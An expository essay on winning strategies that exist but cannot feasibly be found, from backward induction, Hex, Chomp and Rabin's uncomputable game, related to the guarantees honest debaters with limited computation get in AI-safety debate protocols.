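# Winning strategies that exist but cannot be found, and the honest debater with limited computation

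## Winning strategies, true claims and limited players

A winning strategy is a rule that specifies a player's move in every position she can meet and guarantees that she wins against any opponent. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a player has such a strategy without being able to say what it is. The standard example is Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect a pair of opposite sides. The first player has a winning strategy on a symmetric board of any size, but the classic proof does not identify even her opening move, so she can still lose. The same problem may arise in debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, in the hope that the one with the true answer can win. If a winning line of argument exists but takes more computation than that debater has, the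 debater can lose despite having the true answer.

### Finite games and who wins them

The games here are finite two-player games of perfect information without draws. The players move in turn, with no chance or hidden information. Each turn offers a finite number of moves, and play always stops after a finite number of turns with a winner and a loser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* defines a player's strategy as a function that assigns one move to every position in which that player has the move. A strategy therefore has to include answers to blunders as well as to good moves. It counts as winning only if the player who follows it wins every play, whatever the other player does. The two players cannot both have a winning strategy, because if they played those strategies against each other, both would have to win.

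One of the players must have a winning strategy, though. The proof uses backward induction, working from the end of the game to its start. We first label every finished position with its winner. Then we look for a position whose next positions are all labelled. If the player to move can reach a position labelled with her name, we put her name on the current position too and mark the move that gets her there. If she cannot, every move leads to a position with her opponent's name, so we label the current position with his. Because the game is finite, the labelling eventually reaches the opening position.

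Suppose the name there is hers. On her turns she plays the marked move, which leads to another position with her name. On his turns every move leads to a position with her name, because if he could move to a position with his name, the current position would have his name too. So the game ends at a position with her name, and she wins. The marked moves make up her winning strategy. A game with draws, such as tic-tac-toe, needs a third label, and the same reasoning then shows that either one player can force a win or both can force a draw.

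Textbooks often credit this argument to a paper on chess that Ernst Zermelo published in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found no backward induction in it; the earliest proof by backward induction they could point to dates from 1944. Zermelo asked whether the value of a chess position can be defined mathematically and objectively, without appeal to a "perfect player", even where the number of continuations is a "practically insurmountable obstacle" to calculating it. He answered yes, and defined a won position using sets of possible continuations. He also claimed that a player in a won position never needs more moves to win than the game has positions, though this bound doesn't help the player find the win. His proof of the bound had a gap, which László Kalmár closed in 1928–29.

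### A claim as a game

A quantified Boolean formula, or QBF, is a statement about bits, which are variables with the value 0 or 1. Each variable has a "there is" or a "for all" in front. Take this one, over three bits:

∃x ∀y ∃z : (x = 1 or y = 0) and z ≠ y

The formula means that there is an x such that, for all y, there is a z for which the condition after the colon holds. The claim becomes a game when one player chooses values for the "there is" variables and another for the "for all" variables, working from left to right. The "there is" player defends the claim. She picks x, he sees x and picks y, and then she sees y and picks z. She wins if the condition is true for these values, and otherwise he wins.

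Here is the whole game. E marks a position that the "there is" player wins, and A marks one that the "for all" player wins.

```
start                 E
├─ x = 0              A
│  ├─ y = 0           E
│  │  ├─ z = 0        A  (false)
│  │  └─ z = 1        E  (true)
│  └─ y = 1           A
│     ├─ z = 0        A  (false)
│     └─ z = 1        A  (false)
└─ x = 1              E
   ├─ y = 0           E
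   │  ├─ z = 0        A  (false)
   │  └─ z = 1        E  (true)
   └─ y = 1           E
      ├─ z = 0        E  (true)
      └─ z = 1        A  (false)
```

The letters on the eight leaves come from checking the condition, and the others come from backward induction. A position where she chooses z is marked E if at least one branch below it is marked E, while a position where he chooses y needs an E on both branches. If she plays x = 0, he can answer y = 1 and she loses. If she plays x = 1, she has a winning z whichever y he chooses. Her winning strategy is to play x = 1 and then choose z to be the opposite of y.

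The claim is therefore true and its defender has a winning strategy, although she loses at five of the eight leaves. If both players chose their moves by tossing coins, she would lose with probability 5/8. She has eight complete plans, because she chooses one of two values of x and then one of two values of z for each of her opponent's two replies. Exactly one of these plans wins whichever reply he makes.

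The link between true claims and winning strategies holds beyond this example. A "there is" statement is true when at least one of its instances is true, and a position where the "there is" player moves is a win for her when at least one of the next positions is. A "for all" statement is true when all its instances are, and a position where the "for all" player moves is a win for the "there is" player when all the next positions are. Truth and the win labels agree at the leaves and follow the same rule above them, so the formula is true exactly when the "there is" player has a winning strategy, and false exactly when the "for all" player has one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Leon Henkin suggested reading statements this way in the late 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka soon extended the idea to "and" and "or". It was later discovered that C. S. Peirce had explained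 "every" and "some" by who gets to choose the object as early as 1898.

### What it costs to play a won game

The tree for a formula with three bits is easy to draw, but a formula with 200 bits, half of them hers and half his, has a tree with 2²⁰⁰ leaves, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is far too many to draw. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, distinguishes problems by how fast these needs grow with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 200, n³ is eight million steps, which a computer can do quickly. From here on, a strategy is feasible if a player can carry it out in polynomial time.

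A strategy can be feasible to follow even when a table of its moves would be too large to write down. Suppose the 200 bits come in pairs, and the defender wins if her bit differs from her opponent's in each of the 100 pairs. A table of her last moves alone would need an entry for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences that he might have played. Yet she can play perfectly by following one rule, which is to write the opposite of his last bit. Most formulas don't come with such a rule, and without one, the only known general methods have to go through an exponential number of cases in the worst case.

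Going through them takes little memory. A computer can follow one branch of the tree to its end, record who won, and reuse the rest of the space for the next branch, so it never stores much more than a single path of 200 moves. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. Deciding whether a QBF is true is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, because an algorithm can translate any other problem in the class into a QBF in polynomial time. A fast method for deciding QBFs would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

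Nobody has proved that no such method exists. In *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games, Demaine and Hearn describe such a method as even less likely than a fast method for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. They also explain why so many board games are as hard as QBFs. The claim that the first player wins means that there is a move for her such that, for every move by her opponent, there is another move for her, and so on to the end of the game.

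There are three questions about the side that is right: whether it has a winning strategy, whether some algorithm can play that strategy, and whether some feasible algorithm can. In a finite game, if a winning strategy exists, an algorithm can play one by exhaustive search. Only a game with infinitely many positions can have winning strategies that no algorithm can play. Finding a feasible algorithm can be much harder, even for a simple true claim: every whole number N above 1 has a prime divisor. One player names N, and the other wins by naming a prime that divides it, which the referee can check quickly. The second player has a winning strategy because the claim is true, and an algorithm can play it by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on until one divides N. But if N has 600 digits and is the product of two 300-digit primes, that search takes about 10³⁰⁰ steps. Faster methods exist, but no known method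 for ordinary computers runs in polynomial time on all numbers.

Any single finite game has a perfect player of fixed size, a table with all the answers, so asking whether a feasible perfect player exists only makes sense for a family of games that grow, such as Hex on larger and larger boards or QBFs with more and more bits. Even if each game in the family has a feasible perfect player, people may be unable to build it. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, leave open whether every Hex board has a circuit of polynomial size that plays perfectly, even if finding the circuit is too hard.

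A player who could quickly tell who wins from any position could also play well, by checking who would win after each legal move. The proof for Hex establishes the winner only for the empty board, so a player can't use it to tell who is winning once each side has made a move.

### One strategy for all opponents, or one for each

When the honest side has limited computing power, a theorem can give it one of two kinds of guarantee. Under a single-strategy guarantee, one feasible strategy for the honest side beats every opponent in the class considered. Under an opponent-dependent guarantee, for each opponent in the class, some feasible strategy wins, but it may differ from opponent to opponent. The two guarantees differ only in the order of "there is a strategy" and "for every opponent", but even in a game with two moves, the second can hold when the first fails.

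He chooses 0 or 1. She chooses 0 or 1 without seeing his choice, and wins if the two match.

| | He plays 0 | He plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| She plays 0 | She wins | He wins |
| She plays 1 | He wins | She wins |

Each column contains a win for her, so she has a winning reply to each of his choices, but neither row contains two wins for her, so no single choice of hers beats both of his. He has no sure win either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this game to show that even a short game may have no winning strategy for any player if it has hidden information. If she could see his choice before making her own, she would win every time by copying it.

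In a finite game of perfect information between unlimited players, if every strategy of his loses to some reply of hers, then she has a single strategy that beats all of his. He has no winning strategy in that case, and by backward induction one of the two players must have one, so she does. This argument fails once players may use only feasible strategies. Backward induction picks a good move for her at each position separately, and nothing guarantees that a feasible rule can produce all those moves.

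In the game with primes, suppose each opponent has one favourite number and always names it. She can feasibly beat any one of them by naming a prime factor of his number that somebody has written down for her beforehand. But to beat all of them with one feasible strategy, she would need a fast way to find a prime factor of any number. Although she sees N in full, she is hardly better off than the player who has to match a hidden bit. Irving and colleagues note in a footnote that limits on the players' capacity can make a game of perfect information act like one of imperfect information.

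The mathematics of debate uses both kinds of guarantee. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) asks for the single-strategy kind. Its definition requires an honest debater with limited time to win with probability above one half against every opponent, including those with unlimited time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds. In its protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. An honest prover with a suitable argument has one strategy that beats any estimator. An honest estimator facing a dishonest prover has only the opponent-dependent kind of guarantee, because the proof constructs the estimator's strategy by playing the prover repeatedly against itself, which requires the prover's strategy to be fixed first. Game theorists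 call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower learns it and replies, as in the matching game, where she always wins as follower and always loses as leader.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call the estimator's guarantee "much weaker" than a guarantee that honest play wins whatever the opponent does. They give a protocol with the stronger guarantee for both debaters, and say that training is much more stable and tractable when it aims at the stronger kind. The matching game suggests a possible reason. A player who has learned to answer 0 because her opponent plays 0 starts losing as soon as he switches to 1, and by the time she has learned to answer 1 he may have switched back.

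## Hex and the strategy-stealing proof, 1942 to 1979

Two players play Hex on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. One owns the top and bottom sides, and the other the left and right. Each corner cell belongs to both sides that meet there. The players take turns placing a stone of their own colour on any empty cell. Stones never move or come off the board. A player wins by joining her two sides with an unbroken chain of her stones.

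The Danish poet and mathematician Piet Hein invented Hex in 1942, and the newspaper Politiken published it that December under the name Polygon. John Nash reinvented it as a student at Princeton, in 1947 according to Sangwin (2019), *Book review of “Hex”*, in 1948 according to Hamkins and Leonessi (2023), *Infinite Hex is a Draw*, or in 1949 according to Toft (2019), *HEX*. In 1952 Nash wrote a report for the RAND Corporation, *Some Games and Machines for Playing Them*, which the Chessprogramming wiki lists as Technical Report D-1164. Bodwin and Grossman credit his work of that year with the theorem that the first player can win. Hein knew the result earlier, and wrote in notes for a 1943 lecture that the first player can always win in theory if she can see to the end of every line of play.

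### A full board has exactly one winner

Nash's argument depends on Hex having no draws. Gale (1979), in *The Game of Hex and the Brouwer Fixed-Point Theorem*, gave a proof of this that anyone can carry out with a pencil. It starts with a board filled with red and blue stones in any arrangement and turned to stand on its south corner. Red owns the south-west and north-east sides, and Blue owns the other two. A border of extra stones runs around the outside, with each side in its owner's colour.

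Now imagine walking into the board from the south corner along the edges between hexagons, with red on your left and blue on your right. Three hexagons meet at every junction, so at each one you face a single new hexagon. If it is red, you turn right, and if it is blue, you turn left. Either way you still have red on your left and blue on your right, so you never get stuck and never have a choice. You can't return to a junction, because only two of its three edges separate red from blue and you used both the first time.

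The board has a finite number of edges, so the walk has to leave it, and it can only leave at a corner, where a red border meets a blue one. It can't leave at the north corner, because the blue border would be on your left there. If it leaves at the east corner, the red stones on your left contain a chain from the south-west side to the north-east side, so Red has won. If it leaves at the west corner, the blue stones on your right connect Blue's two sides, so Blue has won.

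The two players can't both have winning chains, because a chain between two opposite sides cuts the other two sides off from each other. Hamkins and Leonessi also mention an argument by Schachner. If both players had winning chains, the four sides of the board and a point outside it would give five points in the plane, each linked to all the others without crossings, which is impossible.

The theorem depends on the shape of the cells and on how the sides meet at the corners. On a board of squares, where four cells meet at a junction, a chessboard colouring leaves both players without a chain. Hamkins and Leonessi point out that a full board could have no winner if neighbouring sides shared no cell, and two winners if they shared two cells. The outline of the board matters much less, and the theorem holds for rectangular boards as well as square ones. Silva (2007) proves it for any number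 of rows and columns by induction, removing the outermost rows and columns and extending a winning chain from the smaller board.

Gale was mainly interested in topology. According to the Mathematical Association of America, he wanted to derive Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from the fact that Hex has no draws. Brouwer's theorem implies, for example, that every continuous map from a disc to itself leaves at least one point where it was. For the game, Gale's proof is useful because it is constructive, giving a way to find the winning chain on any full board. An 11 by 11 board has 406 edges, so the search takes at most a few hundred steps.

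### Nash's argument, step by step

Call the first player "she" and the second player "he".

1. A game of Hex lasts at most as many moves as the board has cells, and it ends with exactly one winner. By backward induction, one of the two players has a winning strategy. This step uses the absence of draws.
2. Suppose that he has one, and call it S.
3. She puts her first stone on any cell and then pretends that it isn't there. On the board she imagines, he is about to make the first move, so she can play the second player's part and follow S. Since S is a plan for the player with the other two sides, she reflects the board and swaps the colours. This step uses symmetry: the reflection has to turn his sides into hers.
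4. Sooner or later S may tell her to play on the cell where her ignored stone already is. She then puts a stone on any other empty cell and ignores that one instead. The real board is always the imagined board plus one stone of hers. S gives her a winning chain on the imagined board, so she has the same chain on the real one. This step uses the fact that an extra stone never hurts its owner: it can't break her chains or complete his, and it takes away a cell that he might have wanted.
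5. So if he has a winning strategy, she has one too, which is impossible. He therefore has none, and by step 1 she has one.

In Hamkins and Leonessi's version, the first player imagines that her opponent has already placed a stone and replies to it, instead of placing an extra stone of her own. If he later plays on that cell, she imagines another stone elsewhere. She wins even with the imagined stone counted for him, so by the same premise, that extra stones never hurt their owner, she also wins without it.

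Only the last step is non-constructive. Steps 3 and 4 give an explicit recipe for turning S into a strategy for the first player, so if she had S as a computer program, she could start playing at once. But step 5 shows that S does not exist. In the last step, we conclude that she has a winning strategy because one of the players must have one and the second player doesn't. The proof never uses any of that strategy's moves.

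It would be a mistake to take step 3 as advice to open anywhere. On a 2 by 2 board, where she has to join the top to the bottom, half of the openings lose:

```
a   b
  c   d
```

Cells b and c touch, but a and d don't. If she opens at b, she can reach the bottom through c or d, and he can block only one. If she opens at a, he plays c. He then needs either b or d to connect left to right, and she can block only one. Hamkins and Leonessi illustrate their paper with a game they played against each other on a small board. Red moved first and lost, which they attribute to overconfidence in the theorem.

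Sometimes the theorem does give a winning first move, but not how to continue after the opponent's reply. Bodwin and Grossman describe a game in which two players take turns claiming the links between n points, and the first to own every link among any k points wins. Nash's argument shows that the second player has no winning strategy, and for large enough n there are no draws, so the first player has one. All opening moves are equivalent, so she can start with any of them.

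Bodwin and Grossman also show how little such a proof may help the first player. They take any game without draws and add a rule that the first player begins by choosing which side to play. She then has a winning strategy, because one of the sides has one and she can choose that side, but to know which side to choose she has to solve the original game. Hex players use a similar rule. Sangwin explains that because moving first is such an advantage, most of them let the second player take over the first player's stone instead of making a move of his own. With this swap rule, the second player has a winning strategy, which is to take the stone if it was a winning opening and leave it if it wasn't, but to follow it he has to know whether the opening wins.

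### Chomp

In Chomp, two players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose top right square is poisoned. On each turn, a player chooses a square and eats it along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its right. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses. The first player has a winning strategy on any bar with more than one square, and Bodwin and Grossman prove this in a few lines.

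Suppose the first player opens by eating only the bottom left square. If this wins, she has a winning opening. If it doesn't, her opponent has a winning reply, in which he chooses another square and eats it along with everything below and to the left of it. That bite would have included the bottom left square anyway, so she could have left the same bar by choosing his square as her opening. The player who has to move from that bar loses, so that opening wins. She has a winning opening in both cases, but the proof doesn't determine which case holds or what his winning reply would be.

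Unlike Nash's proof, this one can't rely on extra moves being harmless, because in Chomp an extra move can lose the game. Suppose that only the poisoned square and two others are left, one beside it and one below it. The player to move loses, because she eats one of the harmless squares, her opponent eats the other, and she is left with the poison. A player who has just left her opponent in this position would therefore lose if she had to take an extra bite. Strategy stealing still works in Chomp because every possible reply to the smallest opening bite also removes the square that bite took, so the two moves together leave the same position as the reply alone. The same proof works for any game in which players take turns removing an item from an ordered collection along with everything below it, provided that one item lies below all the others.

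### Wins that somebody can write down

For some Chomp bars we can give a winning strategy as well as prove that one exists. If the bar is square, the first player eats the square diagonally next to the poison. This leaves the top row and the right-hand column, which form an L with the poison at its corner and two arms of equal length. She then copies each of her opponent's bites on the other arm until he has only the poison left. If the bar has two rows, she always leaves the top row exactly one square longer than the bottom row. She starts by eating the single square at the bottom left. When he bites into the bottom row, she shortens the top row to match. When he bites into the top row, the rows end up the same length, and she removes one square from the bottom.

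Both cases in the Chomp proof occur. On a two-row bar, the first player wins by opening with the one-square bite. On a square bar with at least three squares a side, that opening loses, because the second player can bite at the square diagonally next to the poison and leave an L. The first player should open with that diagonal bite instead. Nobody knows a general rule for finding a winning opening on rectangular bars.

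On a 3 by 3 Hex board she can win by opening in the centre, marked X:

```
·   a   a
  ·   X   ·
    b   b   ·
```

She wants to join the top to the bottom. Either of the cells marked a connects X to the top, and either of the cells marked b connects it to the bottom. If he takes one cell of a pair, she takes the other. If he plays elsewhere, she takes any cell from a pair that is still open. She has her chain by her third stone. Experienced players build long chains out of such pairs. Sangwin calls the pairs templates and warns about empty cells that belong to more than one of them. If her opponent plays in one of those cells, he makes two threats at once and she can answer only one, so a few pairs around the centre don't settle a large board.

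There is a pairing for a board of any size, but only if we make the board one column wider than it is tall. She has to join top and bottom, three cells apart, and he has to join left and right, four cells apart:

```
A   B   C   C
  D   E   E   B
    F   F   D   A
```

Whenever he takes a cell, she takes the other cell with the same letter. With this rule she wins even if he moves first. If she has to move first, she puts a stone anywhere and then follows the rule. Whenever she already has the matching cell, she plays anywhere again.

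A line drawn between the two Cs, the two Es and the two Fs shows why the rule works. The pairing reflects one side of this line onto the other, taking the left side of the board to the bottom and the top to the right side. Suppose he had a winning chain. It would run from the left side to the line and then cross it. Her stones would mirror the part before the crossing, forming a chain from the bottom of the board up to the line. She would also have the cell directly to the right of his last one before the line, so he would have to cross below it. He would then be shut in, with his own chain above him and hers between him and the right side. So he has no winning chain, and since a full board always has a winner, she does.

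Hayward and Toft (2019), in *a beautiful game from the war*, draw this strategy with 21 pairs of cells, the number needed for a 6 by 7 board. On a board with n rows and n + 1 columns, the twin of a cell to the left of the line, in row r and column c, is the cell in row n + 1 − c and column n + 2 − r. A player can work that out in her head, so the strategy is feasible on boards of any size. Nash's argument doesn't apply to these boards, because no reflection exchanges a long side with a short one. Removing a column makes the board symmetric, so his argument applies again, but the pairing no longer works.

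Bridg-It, a game that Gale invented, is similar to Hex but much easier to play perfectly. As Demaine and Hearn describe it, one player tries to connect the top row of a square grid of points to the bottom row by claiming links between neighbouring points, while the other claims links to prevent this. Demaine and Hearn class Bridg-It as a special case of a game on networks that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

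Her strategy uses two networks of links that have no link in common at the start. Each network connects all the points without loops, with the whole top row counted as one point and the whole bottom row as another. The grid has one link too few for two such networks, so she adds an imaginary link between top and bottom and begins by pretending that he has just removed it. Whenever he removes a link, one of her networks falls into two pieces. The other network still connects all the points, so it must contain a link between those two pieces. She claims that link, which he can no longer remove, and counts it as part of both networks from then on. When no unclaimed links remain, both networks consist entirely of links she owns, so the top is connected to the bottom.

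This trick doesn't work in Hex, because the opponent takes a whole cell with all its connections. One stone can break a player's network into three or more pieces, and the player's one reply may not be enough to repair it.

### Infinite Hex

Hamkins and Leonessi studied what happens to Nash's argument when the hexagonal grid extends forever in every direction. Red and Blue take turns placing stones, and the game lasts infinitely many moves. Roughly speaking, Red wins if an endless chain of red stones runs from the far lower left to the far upper right, and Blue wins with a chain between the other two directions.

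The infinite Hex board is symmetric and an extra stone still does no harm, so strategy stealing shows that the second player has no winning strategy. It doesn't follow that the first player has one, because infinite Hex allows draws. If red and blue stones form alternating stripes across the plane, or alternating concentric rings, the board can be full without either player having a winning chain. The only part of the no-draw theorem that still holds is that the players can't both win. The argument fails at the same step in ordinary tic-tac-toe, which is symmetric and where an extra mark never hurts, because a full grid may have no line of three.

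Neither player can force a win in infinite Hex. If Red moves first, Blue can choose a horizontal line between two rows and answer each red stone with a stone on the mirror-image cell across the line, shifted by half a cell. Because of the shift, a red chain can cross the line in only one direction, downward to the right. When it comes in from the upper right and crosses, a blue copy of it already lies below the line. The rest of the red chain can't get past the blue copy or cross itself, so it never reaches the lower left. Hamkins and Leonessi note that this strategy generalises the pairing for finite boards with unequal sides.

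So Blue can at least draw, and Red can steal his strategy. She puts a stone anywhere and then does the mirroring herself, with the directions swapped. This is the same procedure as in Nash's proof, but here she can carry it out because the strategy she is stealing exists.

Infinite play undermines step 1 in another way, because backward induction starts from finished positions and this game never finishes. For infinite games in general, proving that one player has a winning strategy or both can draw requires a deeper theorem, which only covers winning conditions that aren't too complicated. Hamkins and Leonessi report that Ilkka Törmä has announced a proof that the condition in infinite Hex is simple enough. Hamkins and Leonessi also conjecture that the game would still be a draw if one player had a head start of any finite number of stones.

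### Three grades of "solved"

In his 1994 thesis, the computer scientist Victor Allis distinguished three senses in which a game can be solved. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play from the opening position. It is weakly solved if we also have a strategy for achieving that result from the opening position, and strongly solved if we have one for every legal position. In the last two cases, the strategy must run on reasonable resources.

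Nash's argument ultra-weakly solves Hex on every symmetric board. The L strategy weakly solves square Chomp, because it wins from the full bar but doesn't cover partly eaten bars of other shapes. Two-row Chomp is strongly solved. From any two-row position, a player can win by making the top row exactly one square longer than the bottom row, unless it already is, in which case she loses against good play. Bridg-It is also strongly solved, since any position is another game on a smaller network. Demaine and Hearn report that Schaeffer and colleagues computed that perfect play in checkers from the usual starting position is a draw, but left other positions unanalysed, so checkers is weakly solved.

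Without the condition on resources, the grades would not differ for finite games, because exhaustive search would strongly solve them all. In that sense, even Nash's theorem is constructive in principle. On a 3 by 3 board there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to leave each cell empty, red or blue, and a computer can go through them instantly. On an 11 by 11 board there are 3¹²¹, or about 5 × 10⁵⁷. Not all of them can occur in a real game, but going through them all at a trillion a second would take about 10³⁸ years. Computers have finished the search on some small boards by using far cleverer methods. Demaine and Hearn say it is an open problem to give an efficient description of the first player's winning strategy for boards of every size.

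The early players had to search by hand. In January 1943 a student named Karen Thorborg sent Hein a puzzle in which White was to move and win. She wrote that she had tried "very many (but not all!)" of White's other first moves and found a winning reply for Black each time. Hein passed the puzzle on to Jens Lindhard, the expert who composed puzzles for the newspaper, and remarked that it is easy enough to construct an unanalysed puzzle. That November, after escaping to Sweden, Hein asked Lindhard which of their published problems were wrong. He thought there had been two or three.

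## Rabin's game: a win that no algorithm can play, 1957

Exhaustive search would eventually find the first player's winning strategy in Hex, but Michael Rabin's *Effective computability of winning strategies* (1957) showed that for some games no amount of time is enough. In his three-move game, the second player has a winning strategy, but no algorithm can play one. Nothing is hidden or left to chance, and an algorithm can always check who won. Unlike Hex, the game has infinitely many positions, because the players choose whole numbers of any size.

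Here, an algorithm may use any number of steps and any amount of memory, as long as it eventually stops with an answer. A strategy is computable if some algorithm gives its move in every position.

### The list and the three moves

The game uses a fixed program that prints an endless list of whole numbers. Suppes (1958) set out the moves in a review of Rabin's paper:

1. Player I names a whole number i.
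2. Player II, who has seen i, names a whole number j.
3. Player I, who has seen j, names a whole number k.

Player I wins if the total, i + j, equals the k-th number on the list. Otherwise player II wins. Player II therefore wants a total that isn't on the list, because if it is, player I can win by giving its position as k. The total is at least i, player I's opening number, which can be as large as player I likes. In effect, player II defends the claim that, for every i, some number at least as large as i is missing from the list.

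Rabin needed a list with infinitely many gaps that are hard to find, and he took one from the logician Emil Post. A set of whole numbers is simple if it meets three conditions:

- A program can list all its members.
- Infinitely many numbers lie outside it.
- No program can list infinitely many numbers that all lie outside it.

Post proved in 1944 that simple sets exist. In the standard construction, we number all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and run them side by side, giving each a few more steps in turn. The first time program e prints a number greater than 2e, we add that number to a set S, and we ignore everything else the program prints.

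We can list S by carrying out this procedure. Infinitely many numbers lie outside S because, for every n, at least n + 1 of the 2n + 1 numbers from 0 to 2n do. Only programs 0 to n − 1 can add a number in this range, and each adds at most one, so at most n of them are in S. The third condition holds because a program e that prints infinitely many different numbers eventually prints one above 2e, and the first such number goes into S.

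### Why she wins and no program can do it for her

Whatever i he names, she can win by picking a number t outside S that is at least as large as i and naming j = t − i. No choice of k can then win for him. With this particular S, she only has to consider the i + 1 numbers from i to 2i as candidates for t. At least i + 1 of the numbers from 0 to 2i are outside S, and only i numbers are smaller than i, so at least one number from i to 2i is outside S.

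If an algorithm could give her a winning reply f(i) to every opening i, a program could print the totals 0 + f(0), 1 + f(1) and so on. These totals would all lie outside S, because her replies win, and infinitely many of them would be different, because the total for i is at least i. But no program can list an infinite set of numbers that all lie outside a simple set, so there is no such algorithm. He has no winning strategy at all, because she has one, so neither player has a computable winning strategy.

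In fact, every computable strategy for her loses to infinitely many openings. If one lost to only finitely many, a program could skip those openings and print the remaining totals, again producing an infinite list of numbers outside S.

She can't get round this by testing her candidates one at a time. She can rule out a candidate if it turns up on the list, but one that hasn't turned up after a million steps may still do so later, and she can't wait forever. His last move is easier, because if the total is on the list, he will reach it by going through the list in order.

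This difference explains why the game needs three moves. In a two-move game of this kind, if the first player can win, he has a winning number, and a program can print it. If the second player can win, she has a winning reply to every number, and she can find it by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on and checking each one.

She can also prove that she is right. The counting argument above shows that every range she might need contains numbers missing from the list, but like Nash's proof for Hex, it doesn't give a winning move.

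For some families of games, no algorithm can decide who wins each game, even though every winnable game has a computable winning strategy. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, describes a one-move game for each computer program. A player names a number x and wins if the program halts within x steps. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the player can win, because such an algorithm would also decide whether any given program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. But whenever the player can win, naming one large enough number is a computable winning strategy.

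### When both players must be computable

Suppose she uses a computable strategy f. He can beat it by searching all pairs of numbers i and k, computing her reply f(i) and checking whether the k-th number on the list is i + f(i). The search ends because f loses to some opening. He then opens with the i he found and finishes with the matching k.

He doesn't need to see her program if they play repeatedly. Suppes reports a further result of Rabin's that if she always uses the same computable strategy, he can discover a winning strategy after a finite number of plays. For example, he can open with 0, 1, 2 and so on, write down each total, and compute a little more of the list between plays. One of the totals eventually appears on the list, and from then on he repeats the opening that led to it.

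Now suppose he has a fixed strategy, computable or not, that begins with the number i. Some number t outside S is at least as large as i, so a program that always prints t − i beats him.

Between computable players, then, every strategy for either side loses to some strategy for the other. The player who was certain to win when both were unlimited no longer is. Both players have an opponent-dependent guarantee, but neither has a single-strategy guarantee. An opponent-dependent guarantee is therefore not enough to show which side is right.

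He can compute a winning reply from her program, but no algorithm can compute a winning reply for her from his. If one could, then whenever he named a number i, she could give the algorithm a program that opens with i and play the reply it computed. She would then have a computable winning strategy, which is impossible. Somebody would have to tell her a suitable number outside S. If she knows one such number t, she can beat every opponent who opens with t or less.

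All this assumes that a strategy always makes the same move in the same position. If she may toss coins, she can do much better against some lists. For example, if the construction is changed so that program e adds the first number it prints above 100e, at most i of the numbers from 0 to 100i are on the list. When he opens with an i above 0, she picks a total at random between i and 100i, and she loses with probability less than 1 in 99, however powerful he is.

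Randomised strategies can fail too if the game uses a different list. Post also constructed sets he called hypersimple, for which no program can list infinitely many non-overlapping finite groups of numbers, each containing at least one number outside the set. Suppose she had a computable randomised strategy that won with probability at least 1 in 10 against every opening. For any opening i, a program could collect her possible totals until their combined probability exceeded 90 percent, and at least one of those totals would have to be outside the set. By repeating this with larger and larger i, the program could list infinitely many non-overlapping groups of this kind, which is impossible for a hypersimple set.

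### A draw that becomes a loss

Limiting the players to computable strategies can also turn a draw into a win. In *Transfinite game values in infinite chess* (2013), Evans and Hamkins constructed a position on an endless board, with infinitely many pieces, that is a draw between unlimited players. Black's king has to climb through a network of branching channels, and White can checkmate it if it enters a dead end. A program can compute the layout of the network, which contains at least one endless path, but no program can follow such a path forever. An unlimited Black can take an endless path and draw. A computable Black eventually enters a dead end or turns back, and White has one computable strategy that beats every computable strategy for Black. In one version of the position, White can move the king back and forth until the last four moves. *Transfinite game values in infinite games*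 (2021) contains a similar result for draughts on an infinite board.

In Rabin's game, player I can't have a strategy like White's, because every play ends. If a player has a winning strategy, playing it against any particular opponent produces a finite sequence of moves, which a program can store and play back. Black has to escape forever, so no finite sequence is long enough. When computing time is limited, a strategy like White's can exist even in a finite game, as in an example by Bodwin and Grossman that uses functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

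### Polynomials and harder wins

Ordinary arithmetic is enough to produce games like Rabin's. *Computational complexity of winning strategies in two player polynomial games* (Jones, 1991) considers games in which two players take turns choosing whole numbers for the variables of a polynomial. The player who moves last wins if the polynomial equals 0, and otherwise the other player wins. Jones had proved in 1982 that some of these games with six variables have no computable winning strategy for either player. The 1991 paper proves that some with four variables have no winning strategy that runs in polynomial time.

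The link with Rabin's game is a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. For any set that a program can list, there is a polynomial equation with a parameter t that has a whole-number solution exactly when t belongs to the set. A player can therefore prove that a total is on the list by solving the equation with t set to that total.

In Rabin's game, she could play her winning strategy if she had a device that determines whether any given program ever halts. She would use it to check whether a search of the list for t would ever succeed, trying t = i, i + 1, i + 2 and so on until she reached a t for which it would not. Longer games may require a stronger device that does the same for programs that use the first device, and so on. For any game with a fixed number of moves, a finite number of such levels is enough.

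*Complexity of winning strategies* (Blass, 1972) studied games in which every play is decided after a finite number of moves, with no fixed limit on that number, and an algorithm can recognise when a play has been decided. Blass proved that in some of these games no finite number of levels is enough. He also proved that one player always has a hyperarithmetical winning strategy, which roughly means one that can be computed by continuing the levels past all the finite ones, along an ordering that a program can compute. These games may need arbitrarily high levels of that hierarchy. In his proof, the first player names a number, and the second has to say whether it belongs to a certain set and then defend her answer. She can only be sure of winning if she answers correctly, so any winning strategy for her gives the correct answer for every number.

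### Finite games and the limit of time

A debate with a limit on the number and length of its statements has only finitely many positions. If both debaters can see everything that has been said, Rabin's theorem doesn't apply, and the obstacle to finding a winning strategy is computing time. Full visibility matters because, as Poonen notes, Robert Hearn proved that team games with hidden information can be undecidable even with finitely many positions.

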